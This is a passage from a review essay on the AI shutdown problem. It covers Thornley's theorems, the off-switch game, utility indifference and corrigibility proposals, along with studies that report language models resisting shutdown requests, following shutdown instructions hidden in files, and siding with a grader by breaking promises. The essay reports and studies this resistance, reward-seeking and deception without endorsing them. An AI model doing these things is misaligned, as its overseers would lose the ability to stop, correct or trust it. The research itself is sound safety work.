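where *f* < *g* < *h*. By assumption 6, an agent that prefers *U* to *P* prefers the gamble with the best chance of *U*, which is Prevent. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another that is available. If *U* is 100 parcels, *P* is none, and the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the gambles are worth 90, 50 and 10 parcels. But the proof doesn't need these numbers, or any utilities at all. Even a slight preference for staying on is enough.

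The assumptions are hard to give up. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless, and one that didn't want better chances of getting what it prefers could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Giving up transitivity wouldn't obviously make the agent easier to switch off. Assumption 3 is the natural one to drop, which would mean training the agent to dislike interfering with the button.

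Thornley doubts that this would be enough. During training, the developers could give the agent a lower reward whenever it blocked the button, until it stopped. But "interfering with the button" is a complicated idea, so the agent might have learned to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training. Or its dislike of interfering might be strong enough to outweigh the gains available in training but too weak to outweigh a much larger one later. If avoiding interference is worth 60 parcels to the courier, it will leave the button alone today, when blocking it would gain 49, but will block it on a day when it expects to deliver 1,000.

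### Where complete preferences matter

None of the six assumptions requires complete preferences. The First Theorem applies only to agents that prefer running to shutting down or the reverse, so an obvious idea is to build an agent that never has a preference between the two.

Thornley's Second Theorem shows why this is difficult if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. If it were indifferent between one short run and two different long runs, it would also have to be indifferent between the two long runs, even though one yields more facts.

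If an agent has complete preferences and prefers neither of two options, it is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between discovering three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer discovering three in a long run to discovering three in a short run. This is the small improvement test that the graduate's two careers failed. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other, and so may have a reason to interfere with its off switch. An agent with unranked options could lack a preference in all 36 pairs, and Thornley's own proposal uses this.

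Completeness also appears in the Third Theorem, which deals with agents that must sacrifice something to avoid shutdown. The First Theorem doesn't strictly cover the courier's button, because blocking it means losing a parcel. Thornley argues that such sacrifices won't reliably discourage interference, because useful agents have to be patient. A fact-finding agent, for example, ought to prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down tonight with 50 facts and running through tomorrow without finding any more. Then it prefers giving up today's 50 facts and finding 101 tomorrow to shutting down tonight with 50. It would give up a whole day's work to stay switched on, and the more patient it is, the more it would be willing to give up.

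A patient agent still might not always interfere, because it could lose more by blocking than it gains, as it would if the courier had to give up 60 parcels. Thornley asks whether developers can ensure that the loss is always large enough, and that gets harder as an agent becomes more useful.

### Sending an agent somewhere else

An owner may want to redirect an agent instead of switching it off. The researcher Alex Turner has argued that an agent that judges its options solely by where it ends up will strictly prefer to accept redirection to a place only if it already wanted to go there.

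Suppose a self-driving van's only objective concerns where it parks at the end of the day, and it values the north depot at 10, the east at 6 and the south at 3. The owner plans to redirect it by radio to the east depot, and once redirected it can't go anywhere else. If it disables its radio first, it can park at any of the three. Accepting the redirection is worth 6 and disabling the radio is worth 10, so it disables the radio. It would accept redirection to the north depot, where it would go anyway, but it would have no reason to prefer being redirected to going there freely.

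There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 6 and 3 to the three depots, and the east depot scores highest in only two of them. With *n* depots and *n* different scores, a depot chosen in advance scores highest in one in every *n* assignments. So the more places the van could go, the less likely the owner's choice is to be the depot the van already scores highest.

The owner would like a van that accepts redirection to *any* depot. If the score depends only on the final depot, all three depots must then have the same score. But a van that scores every depot equally has no reason to go to one rather than another, so the owner will have to direct it every time.

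The score could also depend on whether the owner redirected the van. If the van gets 20 extra points for parking where it was sent, it will accept every redirection. But it will also try to get redirected on days when the owner has no plans to redirect it. A penalty for disabling the radio avoids this problem, but it has to be large enough. With a penalty of 5, disabling the radio and driving north still scores 5 points, which is less than the van gets for going east but more than it gets for going south. So it will go east when told to, but not south.

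Turner's result is almost true by definition once only the final depot counts, but it is useful because it shows that giving the van a different objective isn't the same as making it correctable. The result depends on the simplifying assumptions that the owner's choice of depot is fixed whatever the van does, and that being redirected gives the van no new information. If the van's objective were instead to park wherever was most useful to its owner, and it was uncertain where that was, it could learn from being told to go south.

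### Would most agents resist?

The courier blocks its button because of its particular objective. People who warn about artificial agents usually make the broader claim that agents would do the same under many different objectives. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals.

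Turner and several colleagues formalised part of this idea in 2021. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, and an agent that has been switched off has none. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do. This objection is fair, because the process that gives an agent its values need not choose among those rearrangements at random.

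The researchers Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring training into the argument. In their model, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the right behaviour in the situations it meets during training. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can choose to shut down. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. The altered function fits the training just as well. When there are many such states, functions that favour shutdown are a small minority.

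Thorstad disputes the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He imagines that you come across somebody's unattended albino snake for the first time. You could steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you have learned what stealing is. Language models also generalise from what they have learned, often reliably. Thorstad seems right that a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests in a thousand situations is more likely than not to honour one in the next. It is less clear how far this helps if the new situation differs in an important way, such as by giving the model far more to gain from staying on.

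There are also doubts about whether such an agent would try to survive. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, Gallow found a bias towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but concluded that we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the agent would promote its own survival. Clark answers that if a goal requires the agent to run for some time, as in the courier's case, shutting it down too early makes the goal harder to achieve, and that we don't need a random selection of goals to see this. Clark admits that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

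### Agents that care what people want

The courier cares only about parcels, but Thorstad objects that real agents may have several final goals, including respect for what people want. If so, one has to show that staying on would help with all of these goals taken together, not just with one of them. Whether it would depends on what the goals are and how much each counts.

Suppose the courier also cares about its owner's wishes, and going against them is as bad as losing *w* parcels. Blocking the button is now worth 99 − *w* and leaving it alone is still worth 50, so the courier leaves it alone if *w* is more than 49. Thorstad is therefore right that the argument needs some assumption about the weights. But including respect for people's wishes among an agent's goals doesn't guarantee that it will accept correction either. If the courier expected 10,000 parcels, *w* would have to be more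 than 4,999. A limited concern for its owner's wishes will always be outweighed if enough parcels are at stake, unless the number that could be at stake is limited too.

Whether an agent resists correction also depends on what kind of concern it has for people. Clark argues that an agent that wants people to live well won't wipe them out, but may still want to reduce the chance that they override it, because it can do this without making anyone worse off. Similarly, a nurse who is sure that a patient needs an operation may care deeply about the patient and still steer the conversation away from a second opinion. Clark's argument assumes that the agent has complete preferences, regards its goal as settled and doesn't expect an override to correct its mistakes. The argument doesn't cover an agent that respects people's decisions as well as their welfare.

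Thorstad's other reply is that Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to do anything. The theorem may therefore describe an agent's general attitude to its off switch without describing how the agent responds to a request. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. Without the request, the dog prefers to eat it, but given that Thorstad has asked, the dog prefers to drop it.

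To allow for this, Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request gives the agent evidence, since people who ask urgently for a shutdown probably have a reason to fear what will happen otherwise. It also makes blocking the button an act of disobedience, so an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer satisfy assumption 3. Thorstad accepts the other assumptions for the sake of argument.

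A request to stop gives the agent a reason to stop only if it is evidence of something that affects the agent's objective. If the owner radios the courier to stop because a bridge has collapsed, the courier will stop, since going on would prevent it from delivering the parcels. If the owner radios because of the school, the courier will learn that the owner is worried about children but carry on, because their safety isn't part of its objective.

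The other effect, on what interference means, is a good answer to Thornley's theorem as it stands, but a preference for stopping *if asked* doesn't imply any preference about *being asked*. A dog that always drops things on command may also learn to pick them up when nobody is looking. If the courier obeys every request to stop, a request leaves it 100 parcels short, so it would gain a great deal by preventing requests from reaching it. The agent's respect for people therefore has to extend to letting them make requests. Thorstad's own statement of the shutdown problem includes this requirement, and an agent with rich enough goals might meet it, though the dog example doesn't show that one will.

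Thorstad is mainly interested in catastrophes, where his point is stronger. Thornley says that it is hard to create an agent that always does what we want. This is a much weaker claim than that an agent would cause an existential catastrophe after people had emphatically asked it to stop. As Thorstad says, his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it won't eat him. Anyone who thinks that artificial agents will be much worse than the dog has to explain why. Thornley's theorems don't provide that explanation, because they were meant to help designers identify which assumptions a safe agent has to break.

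### Do present models resist shutdown?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models, which developers now use as agents for long computer tasks, resist being shut down. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked thirteen models to work through a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

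Instructions greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt explained that it should comply even if doing so interfered with the task, and to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

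Google DeepMind's interpretability team then ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the team said clearly that shutdown came first and explained how to comply, all three models complied every time, even when the team said it would wipe them and replace them with a newer model. They also complied without any special instructions when the team asked for a shutdown only after the maths was finished.

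The team took these results as evidence that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. That seems right, but the courier doesn't have a survival drive either. It blocks the button because it has parcels left to deliver, and it wouldn't resist being switched off afterwards. The models' behaviour without the extra instructions fits that pattern quite well. However, a sentence in the prompt could stop the models from resisting, while telling the courier that shutdown comes first would make no difference, because following instructions isn't part of its objective.

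Thorstad thinks Schlatter's results give little support to fears of catastrophe. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, the results come from one study of one kind of task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test that answers some of these complaints. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and looked at what a model did next. They used 50 recordings from each of three collections: software repairs, command-line tasks and real developers' sessions. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, this came to 63,000 tests. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request really came from its operator.

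Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of the software repairs, 3.6% of the command-line tasks and 1.4% of the developers' sessions. The rates varied a lot between models. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models couldn't check the signature, and another in which they hid 32 shutdown requests in files and query results that each model read as part of its work. In that last case the model ought to ignore the request. The results for the command-line tasks were:

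| Model | Didn't comply, could check | Didn't comply, couldn't check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

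A model may ignore a shutdown request because it doubts the request is genuine, rather than because it strongly prefers to keep running. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. Gemini stopped for almost anyone, which makes it easy for its operator to shut down, but also easy for other people to.

Suspicion doesn't explain all of the failures. In the developers' sessions, about 61% came after the model had checked the signature and found that the request was genuine. Among the failures there with a recorded reason, the model put the task first in 26% and said the task was nearly finished in another 8%. Kimi was told in one request that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop at once, and it took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A model's stated reason may not be what caused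 its behaviour, and about half of the failures in the software repairs had no stated reason.

If these models worked for their tasks as the courier works for parcels, they should object least when there was no task left to finish. In all three collections, they complied most often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task. This is only weak evidence, because the failure rate in the developers' sessions was 0.3% for cancelled tasks and 0.4% when the request said only that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt.

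The timing is harder to interpret. In the software repairs, models were more likely to fail to comply towards the end of the recording. The courier would be more likely to comply towards the end, because it would have fewer parcels left to deliver and so less to lose. An agent that gets credit only for a finished repair might behave like the models, since a little more work would earn it the whole reward. But in the command-line tasks, failures to comply were least common at the end, mostly because Qwen became less suspicious.

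The main problem for the courier comparison is that the models rarely resisted when they could check the request. A model whose only objective was to finish its task would have carried on in nearly every test, but most of the models hardly ever did, and even Qwen usually stopped. They seem to give some weight to finishing their work and usually much more to a request from the right person, which is closer to the mixture of goals that Thorstad describes. Carrying on after a request to stop is also a much weaker form of resistance than interfering with an off switch. In the two collections of benchmark tasks, the tests recorded the action a model proposed to take next, but the action was not carried out.

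### Does training produce one overriding aim?

Even if present models have a mixture of goals, more training might make one of them dominate. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could get high scores by aiming to do the tasks well, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The second strategy works for almost any task, so satisfying the grader could plausibly become the model's single objective.

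The two are hard to tell apart, because a model trying to please its grader and a model trying to help its user do the same thing whenever the grader rewards being helpful. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Then they asked both copies to write code. If *R* is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

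$$R(\text{grader likes it, users don't})-R(\text{users like it, grader doesn't}).$$

A large positive number means that the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons, they used a version on a logarithmic scale, so that styles which were already very common or very rare could still show a change.)

They applied this to four stages of the reinforcement learning OpenAI used to make o3, none of which included safety training. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two of those three. So the model wasn't simply getting better at learning what people and institutions wanted.

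The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its work without that tool. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. If it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

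This is good evidence that what the model thought its grader wanted came to influence its behaviour more, but weaker evidence that it had a single overriding aim. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, so a model may seek reward strongly when coding and weakly when chatting. The increase was clear in some of their coding tests and uncertain in others. They also compared only a few authorities, so something they didn't test might have influenced the model more than the grader did. All of these results come from a single training run.

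Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests gave similar results. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but didn't find the effect.

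The outcome may depend on how varied the training is. Pleasing the grader is useful on every task, unlike a trick that works only for coding. *Physics of RL* shows in a simple mathematical model that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominate, even if such reasoning is very unlikely at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to measure which pressures make a trait spread during training. It is still a guess that variety in training explains the difference between o3 and Olmo 3.

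A model that seeks reward won't necessarily resist being switched off. If it believes that its grader rewards stopping when asked, it will stop. Tests like those in *ShutdownMod* might therefore show that a model is very obedient without showing what it would do if it thought nobody was grading it. It also matters why the model wants the reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want approval for its own sake, like the courier with approval in place of parcels, from models that want it in order to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Their method can't distinguish the two in practice. If a model is protecting another goal, its good behaviour is already a way of resisting correction.

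## Can a single objective be written so that the agent accepts correction?

The courier blocks its off button because it would deliver fewer parcels if it were shut down. Its owner could add a penalty for blocking the button, but the courier would still benefit from staying on in any way the penalty didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare penalties like this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They would rather remove the agent's reason to resist than try to counteract it with a penalty.

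Researchers have tried several ways to make an agent accept correction while keeping a single objective. They have rewarded the agent for shutting down, left it unsure what its objective is, given it no goal except to keep people in control, and scored its actions as if it could refuse correction without penalty.

### Crediting the agent for shutting down

Suppose the courier's objective credits it with 100 parcels whenever its owner shuts it down. The courier then leaves the button alone, because doing so scores 100 whether or not the owner presses it, while blocking the button scores 99.

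The credit has to be about the right size. For a credit of *k* parcels, leaving the button alone is worth 50 + 0.5*k*. Blocking is still worth 99, so the courier will block if *k* is less than 98. If it can get its owner to press the button by giving up one parcel, doing so is worth *k* − 1, which is better than leaving the button alone if *k* is more than 102. With a credit of 120, it would seek shutdown, just as it would if a faster van were going to deliver 120 parcels in its place. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They add that an agent that wants to shut down but can't reach its own button might do something harmful to get its programmers to press it.

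A fixed credit also goes out of date. If the courier wins a contract that lets it deliver 150 parcels, a credit of 100 is too small and the courier will block the button again. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed an adjustment that keeps up with such changes. His example is a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI that valued its own destruction as highly as success would have no reason to make the effort to seize the detonator.

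Soares and colleagues apply this idea to a shutdown button. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal objective and $U_S$ an objective that rewards shutting down properly. After taking action *a*, the agent scores $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S+f(a)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a].$$

The first term adds the score the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected score is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up even a small part of a parcel to change the chance of a press.

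The agent also won't give up anything to make sure that shutdown works. Suppose the courier is building a second van. If it delivers one parcel fewer, it can fit a receiver that will stop the van when the courier shuts down. Without the receiver, the van will keep driving after a shutdown, which $U_S$ scores at −1,000.

| | With receiver | Without receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses | 119 | 120 |
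| $U_S$ if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Credit | 119 | 1,120 |
| Total if somebody presses | 119 | 120 |

The courier leaves out the receiver because it gets credit that offsets any damage a shutdown would do, so the damage never affects its total. Soares and colleagues show that this happens however small the saving and however great the damage.

The credit also depends on what the agent expects *given that nobody presses*, and the agent can influence that. On Route B, the road is open with probability 0.6. If the courier rigs its button to go off when the road is shut, then no press means that the road is open and the courier will deliver 20 parcels. If there is a press, the courier gets a credit of 20. Rigging the button therefore raises the value of Route B from 12 to 20 without increasing the number of parcels delivered. In the original example, an agent wants a coin to land heads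 and builds a tiny arm to press its button if the coin lands tails.

Armstrong recommended using an event whose probability would stay constant, such as a quantum measurement. But the probability that an owner will press a button can change. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* discusses an agent that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%, whatever it does. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, this agent will resolve to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It will then behave as if it had cut the chance of a collision to 25%.

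### A car factory that doesn't lobby

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, repaired some of these faults and tested the repairs in a simulated car factory. The agent that runs the factory gains 2 points for each petrol car it builds until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one it builds after that. It always gains 1 point for each electric car. People press the button after six time steps unless the agent influences them. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

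Without compensation, the agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever lobbying has any effect. Holtman could stop this by raising the score for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman instead has the agent calculate the compensation itself when the button is pressed, and this agent never lobbies.

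Before the press, however, it plans as if the press will never come. In one simulation, it spends the sixth step improving its petrol line and never uses the improvement. In another, it won't give up a single car to prevent a fault that will later leave it unable to build electric cars. Holtman corrects the second problem with a penalty of 10,000 points whenever an agent with the post-press objective could not reach a minimum score. The factory agent then looks after its electric line, and if it builds a second petrol line, it builds one that it can stop.

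The agent could still build an unstoppable production line that makes only petrol engines, because the objective counts complete cars. Holtman expects agents to want control over whatever they build anyway, since their plans may change. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

The factory agent will also take bribes. If a visitor offers it six free petrol cars to delete its compensation, it accepts and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its own objective, the visitor would have to offer 5,006 cars. But the penalty also makes the agent easier to blackmail, because it will then give two cars to anyone who threatens to tamper with its objective, even if the threat isn't very credible.

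Compensation also works only if the agent loses something by interfering with the button. The courier with a credit of 100 leaves its button alone because blocking it loses a parcel. If blocking lost nothing, the two actions would tie and the courier could pick either. If it could deliver one more parcel by using the button's battery elsewhere, it would block. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such a gain is just as realistic as a small loss, because a shutdown mechanism takes up resources that the agent could use for other things.

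Holtman proposes making the button difficult to disable. For example, the agent could be built to stop unless a control centre regularly sends it a message signed with a secret key. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal the key or break the encryption. This is sensible engineering, but it means the owner is relying on security measures as well as on the objective.

### Leaving the agent unsure of its objective

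The compensated courier gets its credit and stops after a press, but it learns nothing about whether it was doing something wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that treats a press as evidence of a mistake. The agent wants to benefit a particular person but isn't sure what would benefit them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

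Suppose the courier is considering a new route. It thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the route would benefit its owner by 10. Otherwise the route would do 20 worth of harm, perhaps because it passes a school. Taking the route without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows whether the route is good and stops the courier only when it isn't, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, the gain from deferring to someone who never errs is

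$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\ge 0.$$

This is another case of Good's theorem about free information, where the information is the owner's decision. The gain is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might be good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good. This courier therefore has a reason to stop when its owner radios about the school, whereas the original courier ignored the message.

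An agent that is uncertain only about how to achieve its objective can still resist correction. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction and isn't sure what produces it. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is certain that satisfaction is all that matters.

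### What if the person makes mistakes?

Suppose the courier's owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the route is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times 10-0.2e\times 20=8-12e.$$

This is less than 4 if *e* is more than one third, so the courier will go ahead without asking. Sometimes we would want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

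They also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. Let *π(U)* be the probability that this person allows an action of value *U*. If the agent's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where *C* is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if people overruled it at random, as a lightning strike might. The first term is larger when the agent knows less about *U*, and when the person is more responsive to how good the action is.

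The agent therefore has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose that after a year the courier is 98% sure that its owner would like the route. Going ahead is now worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so the courier will stop asking if its owner errs more than about 4% of the time. A designer could make the agent less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially if it has many options to choose from.

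An agent that has other ways to find out what people want might disable its off switch, do its research and then decide. Once it has no doubts left, it gains nothing by deferring to someone fallible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable the switch if the human is only boundedly rational. Clark conjectures that in practice most agents will treat their goals as settled.

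*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can make it better for an agent to act without asking. An assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly, but less than 40 if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading. Her answer might be misleading because she lies, deceives herself or speaks over a bad line.

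Good's theorem doesn't prevent this, because deferring isn't the same as learning. If the assistant could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, listening would never make it worse off, but it might book the hotel whatever she said. Neth adds that a sensible agent would doubt whether it revises its beliefs properly, as the theorem requires, because doing so can take more computation than any real agent can manage.

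One could reply that an agent *should* overrule people who are probably mistaken. Clark cites work by Smitha Milli and others in which an agent that infers what an imperfect person wants can serve them better than one that follows their instructions. Neth accepts that overruling Alice can be reasonable if the assistant has reasonable beliefs about her. But the off-switch game was supposed to free designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. If the assistant defers only when it starts with the right beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead. This is a serious objection to treating uncertainty as a guarantee of deference, though less so if the aim is only to build agents that defer more often than they otherwise would.

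Carey shows how badly a mistake by the designers can turn out. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One time in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent scores the bad outcome as +54. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, and ignores a later order to shut down, because it scores both risky outcomes above 1. The error therefore leads to a loss of 50 one time in twenty, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than a working agent could ever earn.

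If the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down on command without considering whether it should, a careful operator can get an average of 0.9. But if the agent can avoid situations where anyone can give the command, the faulty version will do so.

### Making correction the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose that the agent's one overriding aim be to empower certain people, its "principals", to understand, guide, change and control it. The objective would not include parcels or human welfare, and the agent would deliver parcels only because a principal told it to.

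They illustrate this with short cases. In one, a principal asks the agent to draw some cats. The drawings don't give the principal any more control, but ignoring even one order would weaken the principal's control, because giving orders is part of how the principal controls the agent. So the agent draws the cats and mentions that this will use up art supplies. In another case, the agent finds a refrigerator door open. If leaving it open is a mistake, the food may spoil and nobody can undo that, whereas the principal can reopen a door that was closed by mistake. So the agent closes the door and reports what it did.

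Potham and Harms exclude other values even when most people would share them. Their examples of failure include an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and one that gives tinned food to a food bank after its principal told it to throw the food away. Each agent has a motive besides preserving the principal's control. Such motives could also give an agent a reason to refuse a correction, and designers may not have specified them correctly.

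An agent whose only goal is corrigibility might also help to repair itself. If training had left it slightly flawed, it would still want its principals to find and fix the flaw, whereas an agent with a fixed goal would protect the flaw. Potham and Harms call the idea that corrigibility reinforces itself in this way the "attractor" hypothesis. Their paper is a research plan and reports no tests of the hypothesis, which also holds only if the flaw doesn't affect the agent's willingness to let people fix it.

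An agent like this would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Potham and Harms suggest certifying principals, holding them legally responsible, and setting technical limits on harmful actions that apply whatever the principal orders. But the agent may help a principal remove those limits unless it cares about them, in which case control by its principals is no longer its only goal.

They also plan to train agents on a mathematical measure of corrigibility, but such a measure is hard to write. One natural way to measure how much the owner's wishes matter is to ask how much better things go for the owner when the courier acts on the owner's real wishes than when it acts on wishes the owner doesn't have. Suppose the owner wants the parcels to go north, which is worth 10, and sending them south would be worth 6. The difference is 4. The courier could raise it to 10 by arranging for a fire to destroy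 any parcels that go south. The owner's wishes would then make more difference, but that isn't what people mean by empowerment.

Adding up control over time causes another problem. Suppose the owner orders the courier to shut down just as a thief is stealing the radio that controls the whole fleet. By disobeying once and chasing the thief, the courier might preserve years of control for its owner. An agent that maximised total control would disobey, just as one that maximised total kindness would do something unkind if that led to more kindness later. Potham and Harms want shutdown orders to take priority immediately. That rule is sensible, but an agent that follows it isn't simply maximising its principal's control.

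### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

One way to stop an agent from disobeying now for the sake of later control is to make it care only about the score for its present choice. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, combines this with a method for converting almost any goal into one that accepts correction:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any shutdown order or change to its goal.
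2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused.
3. Score the action by that prediction, whether or not the agent really refuses, and add a small bonus if it accepts.
4. Give the agent its score as soon as it chooses, before it carries out the action.

If $a_0$ is the version of an action that refuses updates and $a_1$ the version that accepts them, the new score in situation *s* is

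$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=1].$$

Here $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the predicted total under the original goal *G* if the agent refuses, and *δ* is the bonus. For the courier, with a bonus of 1, the scores are:

| | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Block the button, refuse | 99 | 99 |
| Leave the button alone, accept | 50 | 101 |
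| Block the button, accept | 99 | 100 |

Once the courier can refuse a shutdown without losing anything, blocking the button only loses it a parcel. Any positive bonus then makes accepting the shutdown better than refusing it. The courier also gains nothing by rigging its button to go off when the road is shut. The prediction is based on the courier refusing the shutdown and finding the road shut anyway, so Route B is still worth 12.

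Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that come through authorised channels. Until someone asks for an update, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it did before. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own survival. The performance result also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal.

Agents with the new goal also have no reason to avoid interruption halfway through an action. Hudson calls such goals interruptible and proves that, if an agent has a rich enough set of actions, a goal can be interruptible only if its scores don't depend on what happens after the agent chooses. Roughly, interrupting an action changes its results, so an agent that scores results has a reason to care about interruptions. The courier still predicts how many parcels each action would deliver, but its score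 comes from that prediction, so it has the score before it sets off.

The new goal still has some of the old faults. Hudson notes that it doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates if this wouldn't lower its score. If the courier could deliver one more parcel by using the button's battery, blocking and accepting would score 102 and it would block. Hudson's extended version stops agents from building others that resist correction, but it assumes that designers already know which actions would do this. Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work.

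### How well does the transformation work in tests?

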